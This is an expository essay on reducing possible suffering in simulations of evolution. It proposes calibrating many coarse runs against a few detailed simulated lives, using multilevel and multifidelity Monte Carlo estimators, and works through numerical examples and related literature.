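# Calibrating coarse simulations of evolution with a few detailed simulated lives

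## Why detailed simulations of evolution could cause suffering

A simulation of evolution is a computer program in which a population of model organisms reproduces, competes and dies over many generations. Each organism carries inherited instructions that serve as its genes. Its offspring receive copies with occasional random changes, so they differ slightly from their parents and one another. Some of those differences affect how well an organism finds food or escapes predators, and the organisms that do well leave more offspring. The others leave few or none, often because they die young. Over enough generations, the population develops traits that no programmer wrote in.

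*The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) describes artificial life as the synthesis and simulation of living systems. Researchers in this field have simulated evolution for decades. Their organisms are usually simple, perhaps a string of numbers or a short piece of code, and few people would think they have minds. A civilization with vastly more computing power could give every simulated animal a body, a working nervous system and a world to live in. Such an animal might be sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad. If so, the hunger, injury and early death that drive natural selection could make it suffer. One way to limit the harm is to run nearly all of the simulation in a coarse form that is unlikely to contain sentient beings, and to simulate a small number of lives in detail only to measure how far off the coarse results are.

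### Reasons to run one

Earth's history is poor evidence about how often intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate this with two scenarios. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains on most planets with life. In the second, human-level brains evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both scenarios, every evolved civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where intelligence didn't evolve have no one to observe the failure. Simulating many planets avoids this problem because the simulator can see the failures as well as the successes, but it requires many runs. If intelligence appears in none of 10,000 simulated histories, the simulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it appears in fewer than about 3 in 10,000.

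A civilization might have practical reasons to care about the answer. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever generally stops lifeless matter from becoming a civilization that others could see. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, notes that evidence from simulations for an early filter would be good news, because the main obstacle would then probably be behind us. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest that an advanced AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to locate the filter and judge whether to expect to meet anyone else.

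Another motive is to produce intelligence by evolutionary search. A genetic algorithm repeatedly keeps the best of a set of candidate programs and varies them, and in principle it could produce artificial minds as natural selection produced ours. Engineers have since built capable AI by training neural networks on data, so this motive is probably weaker than it was in 2012, but Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computation required are still useful. They put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10^25 and imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and one that divides the cell into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. Their total comes to between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The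 lower figure looks too low, because their own inputs multiply out to about 10^34 even with models that lump neurons together. Even with that correction, the finest version needs about ten billion times as much computation as the coarsest, which would push a simulator toward coarse runs even without any concern about suffering.

Biologists and philosophers could also use such simulations. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* mentions a suggestion that emulated laboratory animals could replace real ones in research. Saad describes a philosophical experiment in which human-like creatures evolve under many different conditions, to see whether they end up with the same moral beliefs. If their beliefs vary with those conditions, ours may also depend on accidents of our evolution.

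Some of these aims require more detail than others. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an environment that closely mimics nature would be best for breeding intelligence; an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning would plausibly work better. Someone who wants to know what nature does can take fewer shortcuts, because a shortcut that changes which animals survive may change the answer.

### Suffering as a side effect

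Writers on suffering risks (s-risks) have worried about this for some time. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) imagined a superintelligence simulating evolution vast numbers of times on various kinds of planets to learn what sorts of extraterrestrials exist. He added that scientists might run even more simulations of organisms that never lived, to explore the range of possible minds.

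Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It classes detailed simulations of evolution as a possible "incidental" s-risk, meaning a side effect of something done for other reasons. A civilization with difficult goals will want to understand the universe, and it has an incentive to make its simulations more detailed because detail improves forecasts. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a world may also reproduce its sentient beings, and if the simulation is of evolution, many generations of them will live under Darwinian competition. Removing their suffering would take effort and might make the simulation less faithful, so by default nobody removes it.

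The contestable step in the argument is that more detail could make a simulation sentient. Arbital's *Mindcrime* draws an analogy with aeroplanes. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to compute the flow of air over the wings. The better the predictions, the more the computation resembles a detailed simulation of the aeroplane flying. Arbital applies this to models of people, but a more accurate model of a frightened animal could likewise become more like a detailed simulation of that animal. However, some theories of consciousness imply that no digital system can suffer, even if it copies a brain very closely.

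If simulated animals can suffer, faithfully simulated natural selection would almost certainly make them suffer. Kitcher, in *Experimental animals*, credits Darwin with the insight that suffering is "written into the script" of life. Simple arithmetic supports this. In a population of constant size, each pair of parents has on average two offspring that go on to breed. If a female has 40 young in her lifetime, an average of 38 never breed, and most of those die before they can. Tomasik therefore expects most simulated wild animals to die painful deaths soon after birth.

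Assuming technological progress does not halt in the next century, Saad puts the chance that large simulations containing conscious minds become feasible at about 60%. If they do, he gives a 25% chance that nobody runs them on a large scale, and about a 40% chance that people run them at scale without believing that there are minds inside. The overall chance that somebody runs them at scale is therefore roughly 45%. These are one philosopher's judgements, and they concern simulated societies in general, of which simulated evolution would be only a part. The concern also appears in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, a 2025 review that discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning of an uncontrolled "suffering explosion" among artificial agents and his call for a moratorium on research that could lead to one.

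According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), part of the difficulty is that nobody can reliably assess or relieve such experiences. Much may then depend on how easily those running the simulations can avoid creating them. Center on Long-Term Risk argues that if it is very easy to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all, such a catastrophe is unlikely by default, but if it is hard, some of those in charge may not bother. The same should hold for simulated animals. A civilization that is indifferent to them but not cruel might still adopt a method that spares them if it gives the right answers and requires no more resources.

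### The Simming Problem

In the novelist Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), characters set up an artificial universe in which intelligent life can evolve. Years later, in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan wrote that this was what he most regretted about the book. He said anyone who really did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die as microbes evolved into intelligent life.

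Iain M. Banks named the conflict the Simming Problem in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), one of his novels about an advanced civilization called the Culture. He phrased it as a question: "How true to life was it morally justified to be?" The civilizations in the novel simulate the future before making any important decision. Usually a good set of equations can predict how a whole population will react, but sometimes the only way to get a useful answer is to model the individuals one by one, each with a personality. Most people in the novel agree that the simulators have then created living beings with a right to life, and that switching off the program amounts to genocide. A few civilizations switch it off anyway. The more scrupulous either avoid creating such populations or commit to leaving the simulation on indefinitely.

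Banks was writing about forecasts of societies, and his problem is mostly about the deaths caused by switching a simulation off. In a simulation of evolution, death is part of the process being studied, so a promise never to switch it off would not help much. His scrupulous civilizations choose between the shortcut and simulating the full population, and do not consider simulating a few individuals to find out how wrong the shortcut is.

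### Terms and a running example

Suppose a researcher simulates a species to find out what share of its young survive to breed. That share is the quantity of interest.

A detailed run models the animals finely enough that they might be sentient. Each young animal grows, gets hungry, learns where food is, and flees predators if it notices them. A coarse run covers the same season in the same place, but each animal might be only a row in a table that records its age and weight, and the program draws a random number every day to decide whether it lives. Nothing in such a table works like a brain. A coarse run might still contain something sentient, or a detailed run might not, so any design has to allow for both possibilities.

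Suppose each female in the example has 40 young, and 5% of them survive to breed in the detailed runs, which keeps the population level. In the coarse runs, an average of 8% survive. The coarse program may give every animal the same daily risk from predators, whereas in the detailed runs hungry animals take more chances in the open and predators catch more of them. The gap of three percentage points is the coarse model's bias, an error that stays in the average however many runs the researcher makes. This bias is substantial, because at 8% survival the population would grow by 60% every generation.

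Variance is a different trouble. Weather and luck differ from run to run, so one coarse run may give 6% and the next 10%. Statisticians measure this spread by the variance, or by its square root, the standard deviation, which they write as σ. Averaging shrinks it. If a single run has bias *b* and standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent runs has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

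Only the second term contains *n*. With a bias of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2, one coarse run has a typical error of about 3.6 points (the square root of 9 + 4). Averaging a hundred runs reduces the error to about 3.0, and averaging ten thousand barely reduces it further. Worse, the ten thousand results would cluster so closely around 8% that a researcher who looked only at their spread would be very confident in a wrong number.

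Detailed runs have no bias in this sense, because bias is measured against them. They may misrepresent real animals, but comparing simulations with each other cannot reveal that. With the same standard deviation, a hundred detailed runs would reduce the typical error to 0.2 points. But if each run followed 1,000 young, about 95,000 animals would die before breeding, and if the animals are sentient, those early deaths are much of what the researcher would want to avoid.

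### The proposal

The proposal is to simulate many histories coarsely, then repeat a few of them in detail to estimate the bias of the coarse runs. Each detailed run has the same starting conditions and random events as its coarse counterpart, such as a storm on the same day or a predator arriving from the same side. The average difference between the detailed and coarse results in these pairs estimates the bias. In the example, this is about minus 3 points, which the researcher adds to the coarse average of 8% to get about 5%. A few pairs are enough only if the coarse results rise and fall closely with the detailed ones.

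Researchers in several fields developed the parts of this scheme for other purposes. Numerical analysts worked out how to correct fast simulations with slower ones to save computer time. Statisticians calibrate simplified models of physical systems against detailed ones, and population geneticists scale down their simulated populations so that their programs finish sooner. Roboticists evolve controllers in simulation and try a few of them on real machines. Animal researchers who look for ways to get the same knowledge from fewer animals have the most similar aim, though they work with real animals rather than simulated ones.

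No published design seems to use these methods to spare simulated animals from suffering. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, found only a few contributions on how best to minimise the suffering of artificial beings. Anders Sandberg, who studies the ethics of brain emulation, proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice, as Gizmodo reported. That could work in a simulated laboratory, but in a simulation of evolution pain affects which animals survive, and an animal that keeps running on a broken leg would distort the survival rate that the researcher wants to measure. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) raises the possibility of turning simulated beings into "p-zombies", which behave as before but feel nothing, whenever their pain passes a threshold, but nobody knows how to do that or whether it is possible.

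Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend a more cautious rule, the "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", which forbids creating AI systems when it is unclear whether they would deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. If the rule were extended to simulated animals, it would forbid even a few detailed runs, so researchers could not measure the coarse model's bias directly.

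## How a few detailed runs correct many coarse ones

Write *D* for the result of a detailed run and *C* for the result of the coarse run paired with it. Write E[ ] for the average over all the cases the researcher cares about, which statisticians call the expected value. Then

E[*D*] = E[*C*] + E[*D* − *C*].

This holds for any two simulations, since it only adds and subtracts E[*C*]. It is useful because the researcher can estimate E[*C*] from coarse runs alone, using as many as computing time allows. Only E[*D* − *C*] requires detailed runs, and a few pairs of runs are enough to estimate it if the difference varies little from pair to pair.

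Giles (2013), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods*, gives the estimator that follows from this identity. (Monte Carlo methods estimate an average by random sampling.) The researcher makes *N* coarse runs and, separately, *n* pairs, and then computes

corrected estimate = (average of *C* over the *N* coarse runs) + (average of *D* − *C* over the *n* pairs).

The expected value of this sum is E[*C*] + E[*D*] − E[*C*], which is E[*D*]. The coarse average cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for the detailed model however wrong the coarse model is. It would stay unbiased even if the coarse program printed random numbers unrelated to the animals, but those numbers would add so much spread that the researcher would do better without them. The size of the coarse model's error matters less than how much it changes from case to case. A coarse program whose results were always exactly 0.5 too high would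 be ideal, because a single pair would be enough to measure the error.

### Ten pairs in place of a hundred lives

Suppose the researcher from the running example now wants to know how well the animals find food, measured by the share of an animal's foraging trips that succeed. Each run follows one animal for its whole life. The coarse program looks up the chance of success in a table, while the detailed program simulates an animal that has to search, remember and learn.

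The average over 100,000 coarse runs is 0.30. The researcher then simulates ten lives in detail and pairs each with a coarse run. The detailed results are 0.04 lower on average than the paired coarse results, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

The standard error of this estimate, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is 0.05/√10, or about 0.016. The coarse average adds almost nothing to this, because even if single coarse results have a standard deviation of 0.16, the average of 100,000 of them has a standard error of 0.0005.

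If single detailed results also have a standard deviation of 0.16, a researcher who used only detailed runs would need 10 × (0.16/0.05)², or about 102, detailed lives to match the precision of the ten pairs, which use only ten.

With only ten pairs, the usual 95% interval for small samples runs from about 0.22 to just under 0.30. The researcher can be fairly confident that the coarse model is too optimistic, but not about how far off it is. The estimate is also unbiased only in the sense that it would be right on average if the researcher repeated the whole exercise many times. If the coarse model goes badly wrong in one life in a hundred, ten random pairs have a 90% chance of including no such life.

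### When the guarantee holds

The researcher has to draw the detailed cases at random from the full population. Suppose the coarse model is too high by 0.02 in wet years and by 0.10 in droughts, and a quarter of years are droughts. The average error is then 0.04, as in the example. A researcher who wanted to spare the animals might simulate only wet years in detail, since most starvation happens in droughts. The correction would then be −0.02 and the estimate 0.28, and nothing in the wet-year pairs would show that it was wrong. The researcher can sample droughts less often, as long as the detailed runs include some droughts and the researcher estimates the error in each kind of year separately and weights it by how common that kind of year is.

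The coarse model must also be the same in both terms, or E[*C*] will not cancel. This is easy to get wrong. Somebody might make the coarse program faster after the ten pairs are finished, and the new version might average 0.33 instead of 0.30. The corrected estimate would then rise to 0.29 even though the detailed animals had not changed. Giles does allow a different version of an approximation in each term, provided their expected values are equal.

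Finally, the detailed model has to be right, because any error in it carries over to the corrected estimate. Most of the literature sets this problem aside. In *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, for example, Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018) explicitly treat the most detailed model as the most accurate and aim only to estimate its average with less chance error.

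### Why the runs have to share their luck

The variance of the difference between two results is

Var(*D* − *C*) = σ_D² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Dσ_C,

where σ_D and σ_C are the standard deviations of the detailed and coarse results and ρ is the correlation between them. In the foraging example both standard deviations are 0.16 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, so ρ is about 0.95.

If the researcher instead compared ten detailed runs with ten unrelated coarse runs, ρ would be zero. The standard deviation of the difference would rise to 0.23 and the standard error of the estimate to 0.07. Ten detailed runs alone would give a standard error of 0.05, so an unpaired correction is worse than none. Getting back to 0.016 with unpaired runs would take about 205 detailed lives. Unpaired runs do badly because an animal's success depends heavily on where it lives. If the detailed animal is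 born in a rich valley and the coarse one in a desert, the difference between their results mostly reflects the difference between the two places.

Giles pairs a coarse run with a fine one by computing both from the same random sample. His main application is a quantity that changes at random, such as a share price, simulated in short time steps. The two runs follow the same random path with steps of different lengths, so any difference between their results comes from the step length.

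For simulated animals, the researcher could list outside events, such as the weather, where food grows and when predators arrive, before either run starts, and have both programs read from that list. Giving the two programs the same random seed (the number that starts a random number generator) is not enough. The detailed program uses far more random numbers, so the same number may soon determine whether a storm occurs in one run and whether a leg twitches in the other. Some chance events, such as noise in a simulated nervous system, exist only in the detailed run. Pairing the runs cannot remove the variation these events cause, which limits how high the correlation can be.

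Pairing also works less well for yes-or-no outcomes. In the earlier example, 5% of young survived to breed in the detailed runs and 8% in the coarse ones. Suppose the researcher pairs individual animals, and only the coarse animal survives in 4% of pairs, only the detailed animal survives in 1%, and the two share the same fate in the other 95%. The variance of the difference is then 0.049, slightly more than the 0.048 of the detailed results alone. Because so few animals survive, even this small number of disagreements is enough to cancel the benefit of pairing.

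Financial mathematicians ran into the same difficulty with the "digital option", a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above some threshold and nothing otherwise. According to Giles, a small share of pairs end on opposite sides of the threshold and then differ by the full payment. With the simplest way of stepping the price forward, halving the time step halves the variance of the correction for contracts whose value changes gradually, but by his rates it cuts the variance for a digital option by only about 29%. A more accurate stepping scheme, with estimators adapted to it, raises that reduction to about 65%. Somebody simulating animals could probably gain more by choosing a graded measure, such as foraging success or body weight at a given age, when such a measure would answer the question.

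### More than two levels of detail

Between a row in a table and an animal with a nervous system there is room for other models. Numbering the levels from 0, the coarsest, to *L*, the most detailed, and writing *P* for the result at each level, the identity becomes

E[*P*_L] = E[*P*_0] + E[*P*_1 − *P*_0] + E[*P*_2 − *P*_1] + … + E[*P*_L − *P*_(L−1)].

All the terms between the first and last cancel. The researcher estimates each difference from a separate set of pairs, each comparing two neighbouring levels.

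In the foraging example, an intermediate program might move each animal around a map by a few fixed rules, with nothing resembling a brain. Suppose that over 1,000 pairs this program averages 0.03 below the table, with a standard deviation of 0.045, and that detailed runs average 0.01 below the intermediate program, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The estimate is still 0.26. Two detailed lives would now give a standard error of about 0.014, slightly lower than ten gave before. But two lives are far too few to check that the standard deviation is 0.02, so the researcher would have to know that from another source. The gain also depends on the intermediate creatures not being sentient. If they were, the design would replace eight detailed lives with a thousand simpler ones that might also suffer.

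The mathematician Stefan Heinrich developed a multilevel method before Giles did, for problems in which the answer depends on an adjustable setting, such as temperature. Suppose a researcher already knows the average foraging success of a group of animals at 10 and at 20 degrees. The mean of any one animal's results at those two temperatures should be a good prediction of its result at 15, so the researcher has to sample only the small difference between the prediction and the actual result. The same method then works for 12.5 degrees, and so on. Giles came to the idea from multigrid methods, which solve large systems of equations by moving between coarse and fine grids, and applied it to quantities that wander randomly.

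His general theorem covers what happens as the levels get finer, when each run takes more computing but neighbouring levels agree more closely. If the variance of their differences falls faster than the computing per run rises, most of the computing is done at the coarsest levels, and halving the error takes four times as much computing, as in ordinary sampling with a model that runs quickly. If the computing per run rises faster, most of the computing is done at the finest levels. The best number of runs at each level depends on these variances and on how much computing time or suffering each run involves, whichever the researcher is counting.

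### Adjusting the size of the correction

The two-level estimator counts the coarse result at full weight, which is a poor choice if the coarse model exaggerates. For example, a coarse program might make good and bad territories matter twice as much as they should, so that its results have a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.16 but still have a correlation of 0.95 with the detailed results. The variance of *D* − *C* would then be 0.031, more than the 0.026 of the detailed results alone. The simple correction would make the estimate less precise, even though the coarse model carries almost all the information the researcher needs.

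A control variate avoids this. It is an older statistical device that uses a quantity with a known average to reduce the chance error in another. The estimator is

(average of *D*) − λ × (average of *C* in the same cases − E[*C*]),

where λ is a coefficient that the researcher can choose. Suppose the ten animals happened to have good territories. Their coarse results will then be above the known coarse average, and the formula lowers the detailed average to compensate. Setting λ to 1 gives back the two-level estimator.

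For each case, the variance of *D* − λ*C* is σ_D² − 2λρσ_Dσ_C + λ²σ_C². It is smallest when λ = ρσ_D/σ_C, and substituting this value leaves

σ_D² × (1 − ρ²).

The best λ for the exaggerating program would be about 0.48, which would reduce the variance to about a tenth of what detailed runs alone would give. With the best λ, the coarse results affect the variance only through their correlation with the detailed ones, and their spread no longer matters.

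The formula assumes that the researcher knows E[*C*], and the average of 100,000 coarse runs is a close enough estimate for practical purposes. The table gives the number of detailed runs needed for a standard error of 0.016 when the detailed and coarse results both have a standard deviation of 0.16. Without coarse runs, the researcher would need 102 detailed runs.

| Correlation ρ | Detailed runs with λ = 1 | Detailed runs with the best λ |
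|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205 | 102 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 77 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.7 saves only about half of the detailed lives, and most of the benefit comes above 0.9. In the column for λ = 1, the correction increases the error when the correlation is below 0.5. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (Rex and Qian, 2026) gives the general rule that the multilevel form is worse than the same number of detailed runs alone if ρ is less than half of σ_C/σ_D. With the best λ, a useless coarse model wastes some computing but does not increase the error.

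### Coarse models that do not form a ladder

Multilevel methods work best when the levels form a sequence, each refining the one before, as when a programmer keeps halving the time step. Models of animals rarely form such a sequence. A researcher might have an equation from population genetics, a table of survival rates and a neural network trained on earlier detailed runs, none of which refines another.

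Multifidelity Monte Carlo can use all of them. Peherstorfer, Gunzburger and Willcox, in *Convergence analysis of multifidelity Monte Carlo estimation*, describe an estimator that ranks the models only by how closely their results correlate with those of the most detailed one. With a single coarse model it is

(average of *D* over *n* cases) + λ × (average of *C* over *N* cases − average of *C* over the first *n* of them).

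The second part has an expected value of zero, so it adds no bias if the researcher fixes λ in advance. With the best λ, the variance is σ_D² × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*]. In the foraging example, *N* is 100,000, so the ρ²/*N* term is negligible. Each further coarse model adds a similar term to the estimate, computed over a larger set of cases that includes all the earlier ones. Formulas based on the models' correlations and computing times then set the number of runs, and the method drops any model that doesn't run fast enough to make up for its lower correlation. Peherstorfer and colleagues prove that, when the models form an orderly sequence, multifidelity Monte Carlo is as efficient as the multilevel method under similar conditions.

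Gorodetsky and colleagues proved that this scheme, however many coarse models and coarse runs it uses, can't reduce the variance more than a single coarse model with a known average would. This is because the scheme compares only one coarse model directly with the detailed runs and uses the others to help estimate that model's average.

This matters when different coarse models get different things right. Suppose an animal's foraging success depends equally on two independent factors, how much food there is and how often predators interrupt it. One coarse model captures only the food and another only the predators. Each has a squared correlation of 0.5 with the detailed result, so either one alone halves the variance, and the multifidelity scheme can do no better with both. But the two together predict the detailed result exactly. Gorodetsky and colleagues designed estimators that compare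 every coarse model with the detailed runs and so approach the limit for all of them combined. In some of their cases the improvement was orders of magnitude. Two crude models that miss different things may therefore reduce the need for detailed lives more than one model with a slightly higher correlation.

### Finding out how good the coarse model is

All these formulas require known correlations. In practice, researchers estimate them from pilot runs of every model on the same small set of cases. Each pilot case includes a detailed run, so if detailed runs contain suffering, the pilot does too.

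A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. If ten pairs show a correlation of 0.95, a standard 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. At the lower end, ten pairs with the best λ would be worth 27 detailed runs, and at the upper end more than 400. Stanley, Coons and Bomarito (2026), in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling*, note that researchers usually treat the estimated correlations as the true ones. They propose choosing the estimate that minimises the expected loss in the worst case. On a simple artificial problem and on a NASA model of a spacecraft's entry, descent and landing, this worked better than the ordinary formula when the pilot and the total budget were small.

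Two papers from October 2026 show how much these methods can achieve and how much depends on the pilot. Rex and Qian derived exact formulas for how best to divide a computing budget among the models. The formulas cover a large family of estimators, including some that can combine several coarse models. Earlier researchers had to search for the answer numerically, which was slow and sometimes failed. Rex and Qian tested the formulas on the pressure of a fluid in a porous material, using grids of three resolutions. One second of computing allowed either 22 runs on the finest grid or a mixture of 2 fine, 35 medium and 5,738 coarse runs. The mixture reduced the variance at least 150-fold over most of the material.

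The 2 detailed runs that did better than 22 relied on 200 pilot samples, which were used to estimate how the three models relate but were left out of the budget. If each fine run were a detailed life, the true count would be 202. A designer of humane simulations who wants the higher precision would still simulate far fewer lives this way, since fine runs alone would have taken about 3,300. But if the precision of 22 runs would have been enough, the method uses nine times as many lives.

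*Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky, 2026) extends the method to many results at once, such as the survival rate at every age. It replaces the single coefficient λ with a matrix, so that every coarse output can help correct every detailed one. It also replaces ρ² in the formulas with an "effective correlation", the largest share of the total variance that the coarse model can remove.

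In an artificial test with ten outputs and 78 pilot samples, a single coefficient reduced the squared error to 38% of what detailed runs alone would give for the same total budget, pilot included, and the full matrix reduced it to 29%. With 100 outputs and the same pilot, the single coefficient did about as well as before, but the matrix had 44 times the error of detailed runs alone. Seventy-eight samples can't determine the relations among 100 outputs, and the fitted matrix matched the pilot data so closely that the effective correlation appeared to be almost exactly 1. The formula therefore allocated nearly all of the remaining budget to coarse runs and only one detailed run.

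A researcher who hoped to simulate as few detailed lives as possible would be especially likely to make this mistake, because a falsely high correlation is also the result they would most welcome. Dividing the outputs into blocks of twenty, so that the pilot could determine each block, prevented the failure and reduced the error to 36%.

The matrix is useful even when the researcher wants only one number. In another of their tests, that number was the average of ten outputs, and the coarse model moved some of the ten in the wrong direction. Correcting with the coarse average left 89% of the squared error, while giving each coarse output its own weight left 31%. Similarly, a coarse animal's body weight and age might predict its foraging success in the detailed simulation better than its coarse foraging success does.

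Dai and colleagues also tested counting the pilot runs in the final average. This introduces a small bias, because the same runs then determine both the coefficients and the result they correct. But it lowered the squared error in 34 of 36 comparisons and raised it by less than 1% in the other two. It also fixed the failed matrix estimate, whose average then included 79 detailed runs instead of one. If an animal may have had a hard life in each pilot run, there is little reason to discard those runs.

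### Births, deaths and chemical reactions

Most of these tests involve fluids, heat or prices, but the application closest to population dynamics is in chemistry. *Multi-level Monte Carlo for continuous time Markov chains* (Anderson and Higham, 2011) applies the multilevel method to biochemical reactions. Such a model tracks the number of molecules of each substance, and each reaction changes these counts by whole numbers at a random moment. The mathematics is the same if animals replace molecules, and births and deaths replace reactions.

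A detailed run can simulate every event one at a time, while a coarse run can hold the rates fixed over an interval and draw the total number of events in it. The researcher can pair the two runs by making them share as many events as possible. Suppose the detailed model has a birth rate of 10 a day and the coarse model a rate of 12. The researcher generates births at a rate of 10 a day that happen in both runs, and extra births at a rate of 2 a day that happen only in the coarse run. Each model still has the right rate, but the difference between their birth counts after one day has a variance of 2, compared with 22 if the births were independent.

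The resemblance to evolution is only partial, because molecules of one substance are interchangeable and don't learn or pass on small differences to descendants. In an evolving population, an extra birth in one run can start a lineage that never exists in the other, so even well-paired runs tend to diverge as the simulated history gets longer.

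## What a single detailed life can check about evolution

In the foraging example, each detailed run followed one animal because the question was about individual animals. Whether a species evolves tool use, however, depends on a whole population over thousands of generations. If *D* in the correction formula is the outcome of an evolutionary history, each sample of *D* − *C* requires simulating an entire history in detail.

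### Lives, lineages and histories

Suppose the species has 5,000 breeding females, each with 40 young in her lifetime, and the researcher wants to follow it for 1,000 generations. Each generation has 200,000 young, so one history contains 200 million lives, 190 million of which end before breeding. Ten paired histories would contain two billion detailed lives. If drawn at random, the ten histories would give an unbiased correction for any outcome of the history, just as ten random lives did for foraging success.

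Smaller units involve far fewer animals, but they correct different parts of the coarse model. The researcher can replace one row of the table in a coarse history with a detailed animal and compare the animal's fate with the row's. With enough of these comparisons, the researcher can correct inputs to the coarse model, such as the chance that a young animal survives. The researcher could also follow a lineage, one female and her descendants down the female line. In a population of constant size, each female has on average one daughter that breeds, so ten generations of a lineage contain an average of about 400 lives. The researcher can use these lives to check whether offspring inherit traits as the coarse model assumes and whether hungry mothers raise weaker young.

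| Detailed unit | Detailed lives | What paired runs can correct |
|---|---|---|
| One life | 1 | Survival, breeding and behaviour among coarse neighbours |
| One lineage for 10 generations | about 400 | Inheritance and the effects of parents on young |
| Whole population for 10 generations | 2 million | Short-term change in the population |
| Whole population for 1,000 generations | 200 million | The outcome of the history |

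Simulating an animal's neighbours coarsely is a problem when its success depends on what they do. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, describe two types of bacteria that shared a flask for more than 10,000 generations. One type could feed on a chemical called citrate, and the other lived partly on substances that the citrate-eaters released. How well each type did depended on how common it was, and eventually the type that couldn't eat citrate died out. Testing a single cell of either type would be accurate only for the mixture of neighbours in that test.

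### How a small error grows

Suppose some of the animals inherit a tendency to freeze when a hawk passes, while the rest run. In the detailed simulation, freezers leave 1.1% more breeding offspring per generation than runners. In the coarse simulation they leave 1.0% more. After *t* generations, the coarse ratio of freezers to runners is too low by a factor of

(1.011/1.010)^*t* ≈ e^(0.001*t*).

The factor is only 1.1 after 100 generations, but it is about 2.7 after 1,000 and about 140 after 5,000.

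How much this matters depends on the question. If one animal in 20,000 is a freezer at the start, freezers make up 74% of the detailed population and 51% of the coarse one after 1,000 generations. They become the majority after 905 generations in the detailed simulation and 995 in the coarse one, which may be close enough for a researcher who only wants to know when that happens. But if a still better variant arises in generation 950, it enters a population of mostly freezers in the detailed simulation and mostly runners in the coarse one, and the two populations may then evolve differently.

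An error that affects both types equally does much less harm. If the coarse model makes survival 60% too high for both freezers and runners, and something else limits the size of the population, the ratio of freezers to runners stays correct. The researcher therefore has to check the difference between the types, which is much harder to measure than average survival. When 5% of young survive, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the advantage amounts to one missing survivor among 20,000 young. Even if every other animal had the same fate in both simulations, the researcher would have to simulate about 20,000 freezers in detail to find one that the coarse model got wrong.

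Without pairing, the numbers are far larger. If *n* young of each type have a survival rate of about 5%, the standard error of the estimated advantage is about

√(2 × 0.95/(0.05*n*)) = √(38/*n*).

Getting this down to 0.1 percentage points takes 38 million young of each type. For the ratio to be equally accurate over ten times as many generations, the researcher must know the advantage ten times as precisely, which takes a hundred times as many lives.

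A few detailed lives can still reveal a large error in the coarse model, especially about something that happens many times in each life. Suppose hawks in the coarse model catch a frozen animal on half of their passes. If a single detailed animal freezes during twenty hawk passes and survives them all, the coarse model's catch rate is almost certainly too high.

### Why correct averages are not enough

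Even if the researcher knew that freezing has an average advantage of exactly 1%, the advantage could vary greatly between histories. Hawks might be common in half of them, where the advantage is 2%, and absent in the other half, where freezing makes no difference.

If one animal in 1,000 is a freezer at the start, a coarse model that uses a 1% advantage everywhere predicts that freezers will make up 95% of the population after 1,000 generations in every history. With the true advantages, they make up nearly 100% in half of the histories and 0.1% in the other half, for an average of about 50%. The coarse model's prediction is about 45 points too high on average, even though 1% is the correct average advantage, because the final share is not proportional to the advantage. A larger advantage can hardly raise a share that is already close to 100%.

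Variation within a history causes less error. If the advantage alternates between zero and 2% from one generation to the next, the ratio of freezers to runners grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 generations, compared with 21,000-fold at a steady 1%. So to correct the coarse model, the researcher mainly needs to know how the advantage differs between kinds of history, which requires simulating detailed lives in enough of them.

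### Replaying evolution

Even with perfect inputs, a coarse history and a detailed one may diverge by chance. Biologists have studied how much chance matters by running evolution repeatedly from the same starting point. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed this in 1989 as a thought experiment, "replaying life's tape". He doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time, and he thought nobody could do the experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveys 51 laboratory studies that have since done something like it on a small scale.

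The longest evolution experiment with bacteria began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium containing a little glucose, and every 500 generations they freeze samples that can be revived later. The populations had reached 82,000 generations by September 2025, according to The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025).

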